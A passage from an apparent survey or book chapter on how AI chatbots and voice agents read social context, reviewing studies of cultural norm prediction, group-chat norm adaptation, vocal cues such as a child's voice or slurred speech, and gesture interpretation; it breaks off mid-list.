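Sarmiento et al. (2024), who studied teenagers' use of social media, propose expanding context collapse beyond mixed audiences to include distorted time, unstable meaning, and platforms with conflicting purposes. The last of these applies well to the chatbot, because a lesson, a consultation and family life have different aims even when the same people take part. Time also matters if the chatbot keeps a history, because a reply that suited the mother in March may still be on the tablet when her daughter picks it up in May.

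The obvious remedy is to separate the settings again by giving the school, the clinic and the family their own versions of the chatbot, each with its own system prompt and stored conversations. This establishes the place and most of the roles, which may be nearly enough for a school or a clinic. It helps less with a family, whose members share an account and change roles during the day. The chatbot still has to infer or ask who the audience is, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick's checklist requires.

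### Knowing what is acceptable where

A model that knows it is answering someone at a funeral also has to know what people expect at funerals. There is good evidence on this for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for every scenario.

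The model's predictions were closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average rating while the participants were giving their own. Someone who saw nothing wrong with singing on a bus was scored as less accurate for having an unusual opinion. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness report what they think the shared standard is, which is probably true of belching in church and less so of holding hands at the movies. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, largely removes the problem by comparing six models with 320 people's estimates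 of the norms. The models still clearly beat the average person.

The follow-up also found that different models make similar mistakes, so averaging their answers helps little. People's individual estimates were much worse, but their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The most accurate estimates came from combining people and models.

Some of GPT-4.5's largest errors came from misjudging a behaviour in a particular place. It rated reading in church at 2.7, whereas the participants, who may have been thinking of prayer books, gave it 6.4. It also rated kissing at the movies at 7.4, almost three points higher than the participants did.

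### The same situations in 90 societies

Models do much worse on how norms differ between societies. The human evidence comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Its scenarios each combined one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying, kissing, bargaining or using a mobile phone, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a job interview, a bus or a party. Participants rated the scenarios on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 to +2.5.

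Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario in each society. They put every question to each model five times and averaged the answers. They began with GPT-5, found two patterns in its answers, and registered both as predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held for all three models.

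Their two main measures concern the size and the pattern of the differences between societies. For the size, they took one scenario at a time and calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the 90 societies' ratings. If SD(model) is the spread in a model's estimates and SD(survey) is the spread in the survey, then

compression = SD(model) / SD(survey).

A value of 1 means the model estimates differences between the societies of the right size, and a value below 1 means it underestimates them. For the pattern, they calculated the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey's ratings across the societies. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall in step with the ratings, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

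A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three societies rate kissing on a bus at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 gets the pattern exactly right but shows only 40% of the spread. A model that estimates +1, 0 and −1 shows the full spread but gets the pattern backwards.

The four models did badly on both. The table gives averages over the 150 scenarios. Its last column gives a different correlation, calculated across the scenarios within each society and then averaged over the societies.

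| Model | Spread between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column matters for anyone building a chatbot. Within a given society, the models are fairly accurate about which behaviours suit which situations, though less so in African societies (0.76 to 0.79) than in Western ones (0.86 to 0.91). They mostly fail to capture how one society differs from another. The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, spreading their ratings at least a third more widely than the survey's, but more than halved the differences between societies.

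Survey noise explains little of this. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, the models' spread was still only 47% to 54% of the true figure, and the correlations rose only to 0.26–0.40.

The sample is a more serious concern. The participants were volunteers, and on average 70% of those in each society were students, so the results may not reflect what a whole country thinks. The results on belief in God and on attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality did correlate well with those of nationally representative surveys, though. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the student ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

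Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey across societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on scenarios that participants considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so the training text would contain more about those differences. Travel advice, for example, often warns couples about kissing in public but rarely covers how acceptable it is to talk on a bus. The explanation is plausible, but 15 behaviours are too few to establish it.

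Testing the models in the local language, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. The models also estimated larger differences between societies, recovering 22% to 69% of the missing spread, but these estimates weren't always more accurate. In a test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the added variation matched the survey better in two of the models but not in the other two. No model, in either English or Arabic, reproduced the differences between respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

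Many users never mention where they live, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models without naming a society. Three models then gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States, while Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. But when compared with people's actual ratings in the 90 societies, these default answers were closer to the ratings of at least three other societies than to those of the Americans surveyed. A user in Hanoi who asks whether it is rude to take a call in a restaurant may therefore get an answer that doesn't reflect Vietnamese norms and only roughly reflects American ones.

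The success in the United States doesn't extend to the world as a whole. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's average than 82% of that society's participants did, but the figure ranged from 17% in one society to 99% in another. For the other three models, the mean was between 46% and 58%. Eriksson and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these numbers because the models' reasoning settings differed.

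The researchers can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out. The four models are also no longer the newest, and the researchers used two newer ones, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to review drafts of the paper. Until somebody repeats the test on newer systems, a developer should not rely on a model to identify how local manners differ from its defaults.

### Norms that a group never states

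Groups much smaller than a country, such as a family, an office or a group of friends, have habits that no survey covers, and a newcomer learns them by watching. In *LoSoNA* (Local Social Norm Adaptation), Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) tested whether models can do this in group chats.

Each test gives the model a role as a member of the group, short descriptions of the other members, and a chat of 20 to 34 messages. In two or three of these messages, other members follow an unstated norm. The model then replies to the last message. In one group, members answer yes-or-no questions with a bare "yes" or "no". In other groups, they never apologise when someone points out an obvious mistake, or they respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy.

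Winiarek and colleagues used a generator to write the chats, then selected 38 by hand, covering 22 norms. They tested eight models under four sets of instructions. In the plainest, they asked only for the next message. In another, they asked the model to reply only to the latest message, and in a third, to fit the group's tone and habits. In the most explicit, they mentioned that the conversation might contain a "repeated local pattern or norm", without naming it. For each scenario, they took three replies from each model under each set of instructions, and the model passed if at least two replies followed the norm.

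With the plain instruction, the models passed 33.2% of the scenarios on average. Asking them to fit the group's habits made no real difference (32.2%). Telling them that a norm might apply raised the average to 46.1%, but almost all of the gain came from a few models.

| Model | Plain instruction | Told a norm may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
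| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

When asked simply to fit the group's habits, the two best models evidently failed mainly because they did not use the group's past behaviour as a guide, rather than because they could not work out the norm. With this instruction, Gemini passed 47.4% of the scenarios and Claude Fable 5 passed 44.7%. Both passed more than 80% with the most explicit instruction, which was worded much the same but mentioned a possible norm without saying what it was. During development, the researchers also tried a blunter prompt that told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies. Such prompts can bring scores close to the maximum.

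Winiarek and colleagues built the test from scenarios in which ordinary assistant manners tend to fail, so the low scores don't mean that models misjudge two thirds of real group chats. The researchers removed the demonstrations from each candidate scenario, had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer the last message, and discarded the scenario if that answer already followed the norm. This filtering makes sense for a test of adaptation, but it leaves out groups whose norms a polite chatbot would follow anyway.

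The test is also small. Each scenario is worth 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for Gemini's best score runs from 71% to 95%, so its lead over Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. The chats are synthetic and in English, and each tests a single norm, whereas real groups have several norms at once and don't always agree on them.

One Gemini model screened the scenarios, and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the replies, including its own, which could have favoured Gemini. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. In most of the other 15, the judge had failed a reply that the human would have passed, so the published scores may be somewhat low. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge all the replies again, and the main pattern stayed the same. Since Claude Fable 5 improved by a similarly large amount under the same instruction, favouritism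 towards Gemini is unlikely to explain the result, though it may affect the exact figures.

### Recognising a norm and following it

Recognising a norm means being able to tell what a group expects and when, while following it means acting on that expectation. The survey studies test only recognition, because a model predicts, for example, how people in Turkey rate flirting at work, but doesn't have to act on the norm. LoSoNA scores only behaviour, so a model that apologises despite a ban on apologies fails whether or not it noticed the ban.

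It is therefore unclear why the hint worked so well. It may have helped the models identify the group's habit, or it may have made them more likely to drop their usual politeness. Asking each model after its reply what habit it had identified in the group would help distinguish between these explanations.

Recognizing a social norm is useful even when the model shouldn't conform to it. Suppose a woman wants help preparing for a family meeting where, by custom, the younger women wait until the elders have spoken. If the chatbot doesn't account for the custom, it may write her an opening speech that turns her relatives against her. If it recognizes the custom, it can tell her what to expect without endorsing the custom, and leave her to decide whether to break it.

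When a model is writing in a group, there is a good case for following most local norms. The members are entitled to set the tone of their own conversation, and it is rude for a newcomer to insist on different manners. A chatbot's usual manners are also not neutral if they come from a model's approximation of American behavior. If a group wants "yes" or "no" without an explanation, that request is harmless, and the model's habit of writing more is no reason to refuse it.

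Rejecting a norm requires a serious reason, such as dishonesty or harm to somebody. Winiarek and colleagues warn that models better at picking up norms may also copy harmful behaviour when a group rewards it.

Some norms in LoSoNA can conflict with accuracy. One requires members to give their assessments without hedging. If an engineer in that group asks whether a software update is safe to release and the model is only fairly confident, a flat "yes" would mislead people who may act on it. But the model can often be both direct and accurate, for example by saying "Two tests haven't finished. Wait for them." Similarly, in a group that never apologises, it can correct its own mistake at once and say exactly what was wrong, without apologising.

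At other times the conflict comes from misjudging when the norm applies. In one of LoSoNA's norms, members greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. That may be affectionate when someone has failed a driving test for the third time. But if the same person wrote that his mother's scan had found a tumour, his friends would probably drop the sarcasm, and a model that kept it up would break the norm as the group understands it. Winiarek and colleagues consider learning when a norm applies an especially important part of joining a group, but a single reply to a single message can test very little of this.

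A model should not follow every norm that a group really holds. If the members of a chat habitually mock a newcomer's accent, the model should recognise the pattern and stay out of it. Choosing among norms in this way could be seen as imposing the developer's values on people who never asked for them. That objection has some force against a model that lectures the group, but much less against one that declines to join in, since a person who doesn't laugh at a joke isn't imposing anything on those who do.

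It is harder to know whether anyone minds, because people often laugh along when others tease them. One clue is how easily the target could object or leave. Among four old friends, the joke about the accent may well have started with the man who has it. In a work chat between a new employee and her three managers, her laughing emoji is poor evidence that she finds the joke funny.

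## Tone of voice and background sound

A paralinguistic cue is a non-verbal cue in the voice itself, such as pitch, volume, hesitation, slurring or apparent age. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100 such features, including pauses, sighs, laughter and attitude. A microphone also picks up background sounds, such as an alarm or a second person talking. A recording can therefore give a model information about the speaker's momentary state, lasting traits and surroundings.

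States such as hesitation or anger may pass within a minute, and they are usually relevant to what the speaker needs now. A hesitant "okay" is a reason to ask one more question. Traits such as age and accent stay the same from one call to the next. A child's voice can make a detailed answer about power tools unsafe, but an accent rarely gives a model a reason to change its advice. People disagree about whether a model may profile a speaker from the voice at all. Background sounds are evidence about the social setting. A toddler babbling near the phone is part of the audience even if nobody mentions her.

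The same sound can have different causes. Slurred speech may come from alcohol, from a stroke that began ten minutes ago, or from cerebral palsy. A model that assumes alcohol will insult a sober person with a speech impairment, and one that assumes a lasting impairment may miss a stroke.

### What a transcript loses and what direct audio costs

Many voice assistants are pipelines in which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Engineers can improve each part separately, and the language model gets text, the kind of input it handles best. But only words pass from the recogniser to the language model, so if a caller sobs while offering to pay forty dollars, the model receives the offer without the sobbing.

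*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) measured this loss with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. In 150 calls where the delivery or the speaker was the cue, the transcripts included none of the extra "ums" and repetitions. Switching to a recogniser that adds tags for emotions and sounds changed the pipeline's decisions only slightly.

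The alternative is a model that takes in audio directly. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model composes the reply. This design can preserve tone, but adding speech can weaken what the model learned from text. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared speech models with the text models they were built on. Mini-Omni kept 29.7% of its text model's benchmark accuracy, Moshi kept 83.1%, and the paper's own system kept 98.2%. The paper attributes its system's result to pairing each text token with one piece of sound information, which keeps the sequence from getting longer.

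Safeguards can also weaken when requests are spoken rather than typed. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro failed to mask account numbers and other credentials in its responses to 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones.

Assistants also struggle with timing. People reading out a card number pause between groups of digits, and an assistant that treats each pause as the end of a turn will keep interrupting them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Talking Turns*, which found that audio models misjudged when to speak, interrupted aggressively and rarely gave the "mm-hm" signals that show a listener is following. Chen and colleagues' demonstration system stops when the user interrupts, but takes 2.7 seconds on average to start answering. People usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second, so a caller may take the longer silence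 for reluctance or a dropped line.

### The same words in a different voice

The most relevant VoxSafeBench tests keep the words fixed and harmless and change one audible detail. A text model and a human reviewer first checked that each request would be unremarkable from an adult in a quiet room. The researchers then told every tested model that the right response might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background, without saying what to listen for. Ordinary users don't give this reminder, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do in everyday use.

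Another language model graded the replies. A reply counted as cue-aware if it mentioned the cue and then either declined or gave a warning before answering. The table shows the percentage of cue-aware replies in English and Chinese combined. For the last column, the researchers put the cue into words, such as "The speaker is a child", gave it to three text models with the request, and took the safest result.

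| Audible cue and example request | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni (reasoning) | Cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's voice asks how to use a power drill | 39.5 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 92.5 |
| An angry voice asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife | 16.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 88.8 |
| A slurred voice asks how to start a car and drive away | 76.1 | 40.3 | 2.7 | 25.9 | 100.0 |
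| An adult asks about extreme film violence while a child is audible | 42.5 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 99.5 |

GPT-4o-Audio answered every one of the children's requests as if an adult had asked. The last column is a generous standard because it takes the best of three models, but Gemini 3 Pro alone shows the same pattern. Its score rose from 39.5% to 85.0% for a child's voice and from 42.5% to 75.0% for a child in the background when the cue was in writing.

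When asked directly, the models could often tell whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Gemini 3 Pro was right 83.1% of the time. Qwen3-Omni without its reasoning mode was right 90.0% of the time, yet only 0.5% of its replies to children took their age into account.

Anger is harder to interpret. Even when told in writing that the speaker was angry, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 32.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned that they should calm the speaker down first. But the expected reply may also be wrong for some speakers. For example, a cook who has just burnt the onions can sound furious but only want advice on holding the knife.

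The grading also gives no credit to a reply that tactfully adapts to the cue without mentioning it. This can't explain the results for a child's voice, where nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's replies were either plain answers (59.5%) or cue-aware (39.5%). For anger, though, 24% of its replies were neither, and some of those may have been reasonable.

Most of the speech was synthetic. Three adults also recorded some of the scripts, including those for anger and for a child in the background, and the average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the child-voice or slurred-speech tests with human recordings.

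#### When the voice should make no difference

In VoxSafeBench's fairness tests, a model should ignore the speaker's voice. For example, a male and a female voice each read the same description of a computer science degree and ten years of technical leadership, and the model must choose who would make the better chief architect. A fair answer treats the two as equal or declines to choose. On English questions about occupations, Gemini 3 Pro answered fairly 56.4% of the time when a written description stated the difference between the candidates, but only 0.4% of the time when the difference was in the audio.

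This was partly because the question offered no neutral option. Adding one raised the models' average rate of fair answers from 2.8% to 14.3%, but about six in seven answers still favoured one of two identical candidates.

For occupations where most workers are women, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that followed the stereotype was 44.8 percentage points higher than the share that went against it. Gemini 3 Pro's preference between calm and emotional speakers reversed between English and Chinese versions of the question, even though the recordings were identical.

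Training a model to respond more strongly to voices in general could therefore improve its answers to children but make its hiring advice worse. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests whether speech models recognise demographic cues, personalise their replies when a user asks, and avoid stereotyping when the user hasn't asked for personalisation.

#### Bystanders

In the bystander privacy test, the user asks for advice on something sensitive, such as a stigmatised diagnosis, while other people talk in the background. A model passes if it warns the user, pauses or defers the answer. Gemini 3 Pro passed in 94.3% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 72.8%, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni in 50.3%, and GPT-4o-Audio in 8.3%.

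Gemini 3 Pro's result is less reassuring than it looks, because in 62.0% of the English cases it gave a warning and then answered anyway. That may be fine on a screen, but if a smart speaker in a shared living room warns that other people may be listening and then immediately discusses the diagnosis, the user has no chance to stop it.

In a related test, one person tells the model a secret and another person later asks for it, so the model has to tell their voices apart. Gemini 3 Pro, the best system tested, gave the secret to the wrong person about 36% of the time.

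### The perception–action gap

A perception–action gap is a model's failure to act on a cue that it can identify when asked directly. To show this gap, an experiment has to rule out two simpler explanations: that the model can't detect the cue, or that it doesn't know the right response.

*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on tasks that have a checkable result. In each of 480 scenarios, a simulated customer asks for something, such as a cheap flight, but leaves three needs out of the opening request. The flight customer needs a nonstop flight and would prefer a short one in the daytime. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options, or confirm a choice. If it recommends a night flight that is otherwise suitable, the customer says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. A good assistant would ask what was wrong, and the customer would then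 explain. The assistant succeeds if it ends with the best-fitting option.

Two audio models succeeded in 14.3% of scenarios on average when given only a transcript, and in just 15.1% when given the audio as well. In another version, the researchers had the model first judge from the audio whether the customer was satisfied and write a note of its judgment. The model then chose its next step using the note and the transcript, and success rose to 39.6%. When the researchers supplied a correct note instead, success was almost the same, at 40.5%.

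In a separate listening test, the main model could tell satisfied from unsatisfied customers in 85% of clips, compared with 92% for people. So the model could usually detect the hesitation, and it could use the information once it was in words. But when given the recording and transcript together, it mostly failed to connect the two. The sound didn't help when customers stated their preferences outright, because the hesitation then added little to what the assistant already knew.

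The size of the improvement calls for some caution. Asking whether the customer is satisfied directs the model's attention to what matters, so part of the benefit may come from the question rather than from writing down the answer. Liu and colleagues did not test the same two steps with a transcript alone, but they did test five text models on 48 of the scenarios with different notes. Correct notes raised success from 34.8% to 68.1%, while a note that always described the customer as unsatisfied raised it to 53.3%. More than half of the gain could therefore come from any prompt to keep asking. The two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, were also small, at seven billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025.

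#### An audit of audio judges

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) shows how much the performance of audio judges, the models developers use to grade voice assistants' replies, can depend on how a question directs attention. A judge that misses tone could reward an assistant that misses it too.

One test used 189 sentences, each recorded twice with different emotions, and a suitable reply for each recording. In the ordinary format, the model acting as judge received one recording and both replies and had to pick the better reply, so guessing would give 50%. In the easier format, it received both recordings and had to match them with the replies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% in the easier format but 65.3% in the ordinary one, even when told to focus on emotion and tone. GPT-4o stayed close to 50% in both.

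The researchers also tested the two component skills separately, by asking models to identify the speaker's emotion and to choose a suitable reply when the emotion was stated in text. On 19% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro answered both questions correctly but still chose the wrong reply on the combined task, which Miller and colleagues call a "Potemkin" failure. GPT-4o more often failed because it didn't recognise the emotion.

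A second task used longer conversations that differed only in when the user became frustrated. The timing indicated which mistake the assistant should address. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.6% with one recording, barely better than guessing, while five human listeners scored between 88% and 92%. The listeners' scores on the single sentences had ranged from 62% to 100%, so some of those recordings may have been ambiguous.

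### Where vocal information fades

If a model can identify a tone but doesn't act on it, the information must fade or go unused somewhere between the sound and the reply. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, looked for where this happens in four open models. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. At each layer of a network, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the style from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it.

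In the late layers of the audio encoders, the probes were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. This was true even of Whisper, which OpenAI trained to produce transcripts. Most of the information also remained after the projector in the two models where the researchers measured it. Yet the three models that can answer questions were right only 19.7% to 53.7% of the time when asked to describe the speaker's tone.

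A model can keep information about tone without using it. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could easily detect style through to the language model's last layer, yet the model gave the worst descriptions. Qwen2.5-Omni gave the best, even though some of the information faded inside its language model, from 81% to 74%. Koduru and colleagues credit its training to produce speech as well as text, which is a reasonable explanation but rests on very few models. A third model, Chroma, seems to have relied mostly on the words, since it described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the laughing one.

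Models can also miss milder tones. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave eight models questions in a neutral or mildly frustrated synthetic voice. The models included Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the newest in any of these studies. When the words were neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners classified 65.3% of excerpts correctly, so the frustration was subtle but audible. Seven of the eight models detected strong acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips.

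The models didn't report mild frustration even when asked, so this isn't a perception–action gap as defined above. But in the two open models, probes found traces of the frustration in the audio encoder, and these traces grew weaker near the model's output. For some models, a frustrated tone of voice also made a frustrated label more likely when the words expressed frustration too.

The mild frustration made no detectable difference to the accuracy of seven of the eight models. But Luo and colleagues point out that a model can't be called robust to a cue it hasn't detected. If later training makes such models better at detecting frustration, their answers to maths problems may start to change with the user's mood, even though they shouldn't depend on it.

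### Training models to act on cues

Reminding a model to pay attention to the voice helps somewhat, but developers would have to include the reminder in every conversation, and its effect can fade as a conversation gets longer. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the reminder only during training, and applies the method mainly to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni.

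The same model plays two roles. As the student, it receives a spoken request without a reminder and writes a reply. As the teacher, it receives the same request with the reminder and goes through the student's reply one token at a time. At each position t, the teacher and the student each assign a probability to every possible next token. If p is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's, and m is the average of the two, the difference between them is

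JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so JSD is zero when the student's and teacher's distributions are identical. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average difference over the whole reply. Suppose a child asks how to use a kitchen knife and the student begins with "First". If the reminder makes "Ask" more likely at that position, as the start of "Ask a grown-up", training makes "Ask" more likely without the reminder. Nobody has to write example answers or grade the replies.

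The researchers used 1,000 examples, all involving a child as the speaker or in the background. On six VoxSafeBench tasks, the model's average score without a reminder rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, which is better than the 29.0% the original model achieved with one. Scores on general tests of audio and reasoning changed by less than half a point. The results varied a great deal by cue:

| Cue | Original model | Original with reminder | After ParaBridge, no reminder |
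|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| Emotion | 0.0% | 29.4% | 55.6% |
| Child's voice | 6.1% | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Slurred speech | 8.0% | 13.2% | 14.9% |

The improvement for emotion is encouraging because emotion was not a cue in the training examples. A child's voice was one of the two training cues, but the model still answered more than 80% of children without showing awareness of their age. This is probably because the reminder had little effect on this cue, so the student had little to learn from. The same limit appeared with a second model, MiMo-Audio, whose score for a child in the background rose only from 1.0% to 3.4%.

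When the researchers kept the request but made the voice or background harmless, the trained model raised a false alarm in 3.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the original model with a reminder, so it had not simply become more cautious. It performed badly in longer conversations, though. By the third turn, only 7.9% of its replies took account of a child's voice or presence. That was better than the original model with a reminder (4.1%), but it would rarely protect a child who asks two innocent questions before asking about the knife.

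Training changed the model's internal activity almost only in the last two of its 48 layers. This fits the evidence from the probes. If the audio encoder already contains the information, a fairly small change near the output may be enough to make the model use more of it.

Training a model to write out its reasoning about a speaker's voice may work less well. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) reports that this made replies mention vocal cues more explicitly but made the model worse at using them to decide how to respond. The paper proposes using written reasoning only during training and letting the model answer directly afterwards.

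### Voice agents in late 2026

The broadest test of recent systems is Mangla's VoxParity, from September 2026. It covers 28 audio systems from 11 companies and research groups, including nine commercial agents that handle live conversation. The systems act as telephone agents in 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, such as banking, healthcare and emergency services. In nearly every scenario, the caller's words stay the same while a change in the sound changes the correct action. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday, but if a medical monitor is beeping in the room, the agent should put the disconnection on hold.

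To find out whether the sound affects an agent's decisions, Mangla compares it with a pipeline whose language model receives only a transcript:

gain = (agent with audio − agent with transcript) − (pipeline with audio − pipeline with transcript).

Each term is a score for correct actions. The second bracket removes changes that come from transcription alone, such as a misheard number. Of the 23 systems that can also take a transcript, 11 had a gain clearly above zero. Seven of the 23 are live agents, and the only one with such a gain was an older version of Gemini Live based on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.8 Live and OpenAI's two systems did not have one.

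Most of the errors were the dangerous kind. The 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time when the sound indicated a need for protection, and overreacted to 12% of ordinary calls. About 20 volunteers who played the same scenarios as a game made the two kinds of error at similar rates, 18% and 21% respectively. Their results aren't a strict benchmark, because they knew from the game that the voice mattered but didn't see the company's rules.

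When the four leading systems, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni, failed, they had usually detected the sound. All four identified the medical monitor when asked about it, but three scheduled the disconnection and none put it on hold. All four recognised a frightened whisper behind a request for help with hotel luggage, but only one alerted security. Mangla estimates that perfect detection would raise these systems' scores by 4 percentage points, and perfect decisions by 28.

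The systems handled obvious alarm much better than quiet distress. After recognising panic, gasping or grief, they followed the words alone in 6% of cases, compared with 52% after recognising confusion, resignation, slurring or similar states. When the scenario stated a rule connecting the sound to an action, the leading systems did better on emotional calls than the transcript comparison would predict. Mangla found no detectable benefit from the audio on those calls when no rule was stated. Gemini 3.7 Flash handled 40% of them correctly without a rule, and 83% once Mangla added both a rule and a written description of the voice.

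An agent without a rule may have a defensible reason for acting on a customer's words rather than their tone. In one VoxParity scenario, a sobbing customer offers to pay forty dollars towards a debt and says it is all the money they have until Friday. The expected response is to start a hardship review instead of taking the payment, but Mangla accepts that readers may disagree. Some customers would be grateful for the review, and others would want to pay what they had offered and end the call.

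The evidence on emotion also rests almost entirely on one synthetic voice. People rated only a minority of the clips. A Gemini model approved the rest, although it agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips where the two could be compared. The central finding held when Mangla repeated the test on Gemini 3.7 Flash with his own recordings, but those came from a single speaker who knew the study's aim.

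## Gesture, gaze and facial expression

A camera lets a model detect gestures, gaze and facial expressions, which a microphone misses. Adam Kendon and David McNeill, whose studies shaped modern gesture research, sorted gestures by how they relate to speech. A machine has to handle emblems, pointing and the movements that accompany words in different ways.

An emblem is a gesture with a fixed meaning that a community has learned, such as a thumbs-up. It can replace speech entirely, so the model has to interpret it by the right community's convention. As *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) notes, a thumbs-up signals approval in many Western cultures but may offend in parts of the Middle East. People also adopt emblems from other communities, so any list of meanings goes out of date.

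Pointing has almost no meaning of its own. A finger aimed at a kettle looks the same as a finger aimed at a cat, so the model has to search the scene for the referent, the thing the speaker means. The gesture can still carry some meaning itself, since pointing at a person is rude in many places.

The meaning of a co-speech gesture depends on the words spoken with it. Iconic gestures depict a shape or movement, as when someone traces a circle. Metaphoric gestures give an abstract idea a physical form, as when someone holds out both palms to weigh two options. Beats only mark the rhythm of speech. Someone who moves their hands apart may be describing a fish, a gap in a fence or a budget that has grown, so the model has to interpret the gesture and the words together.

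Most hand movements don't depict anything. For *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) picked words suited to gesture and discarded clips in which the speaker's hands were still or out of view. Five annotators then judged each of about 160,000 clips from lectures, talk shows and interviews. Only about 12% contained a gesture depicting the chosen word. Speakers gestured "bye" about 68% of the time and "look" about 1%.

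Timing is another difficulty. In the clips that contained such a gesture, it began before the word 97.5% of the time and ended after it 85.7% of the time. A model that processes only the part of the clip where the word is spoken will usually miss the start and end of the gesture.

Combining gesture with speech helps most when the words are vague. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) describes models that work out what a speaker in a video conversation is referring to. Adding gestures helped exactly where the transcript left the model least certain. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), that people tend to convey spatial information through gesture and relations through speech.

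### "Put that there"

In 1980, Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a system that let a seated user move coloured shapes around a wall-sized screen by pointing and saying "Put that there." Two of the three words are useless without the hand. If someone says the same thing to a kitchen robot while pointing at a mug and then at a shelf, the robot has to go through roughly these steps:

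1. Transcribe the words and note when each one starts and ends.
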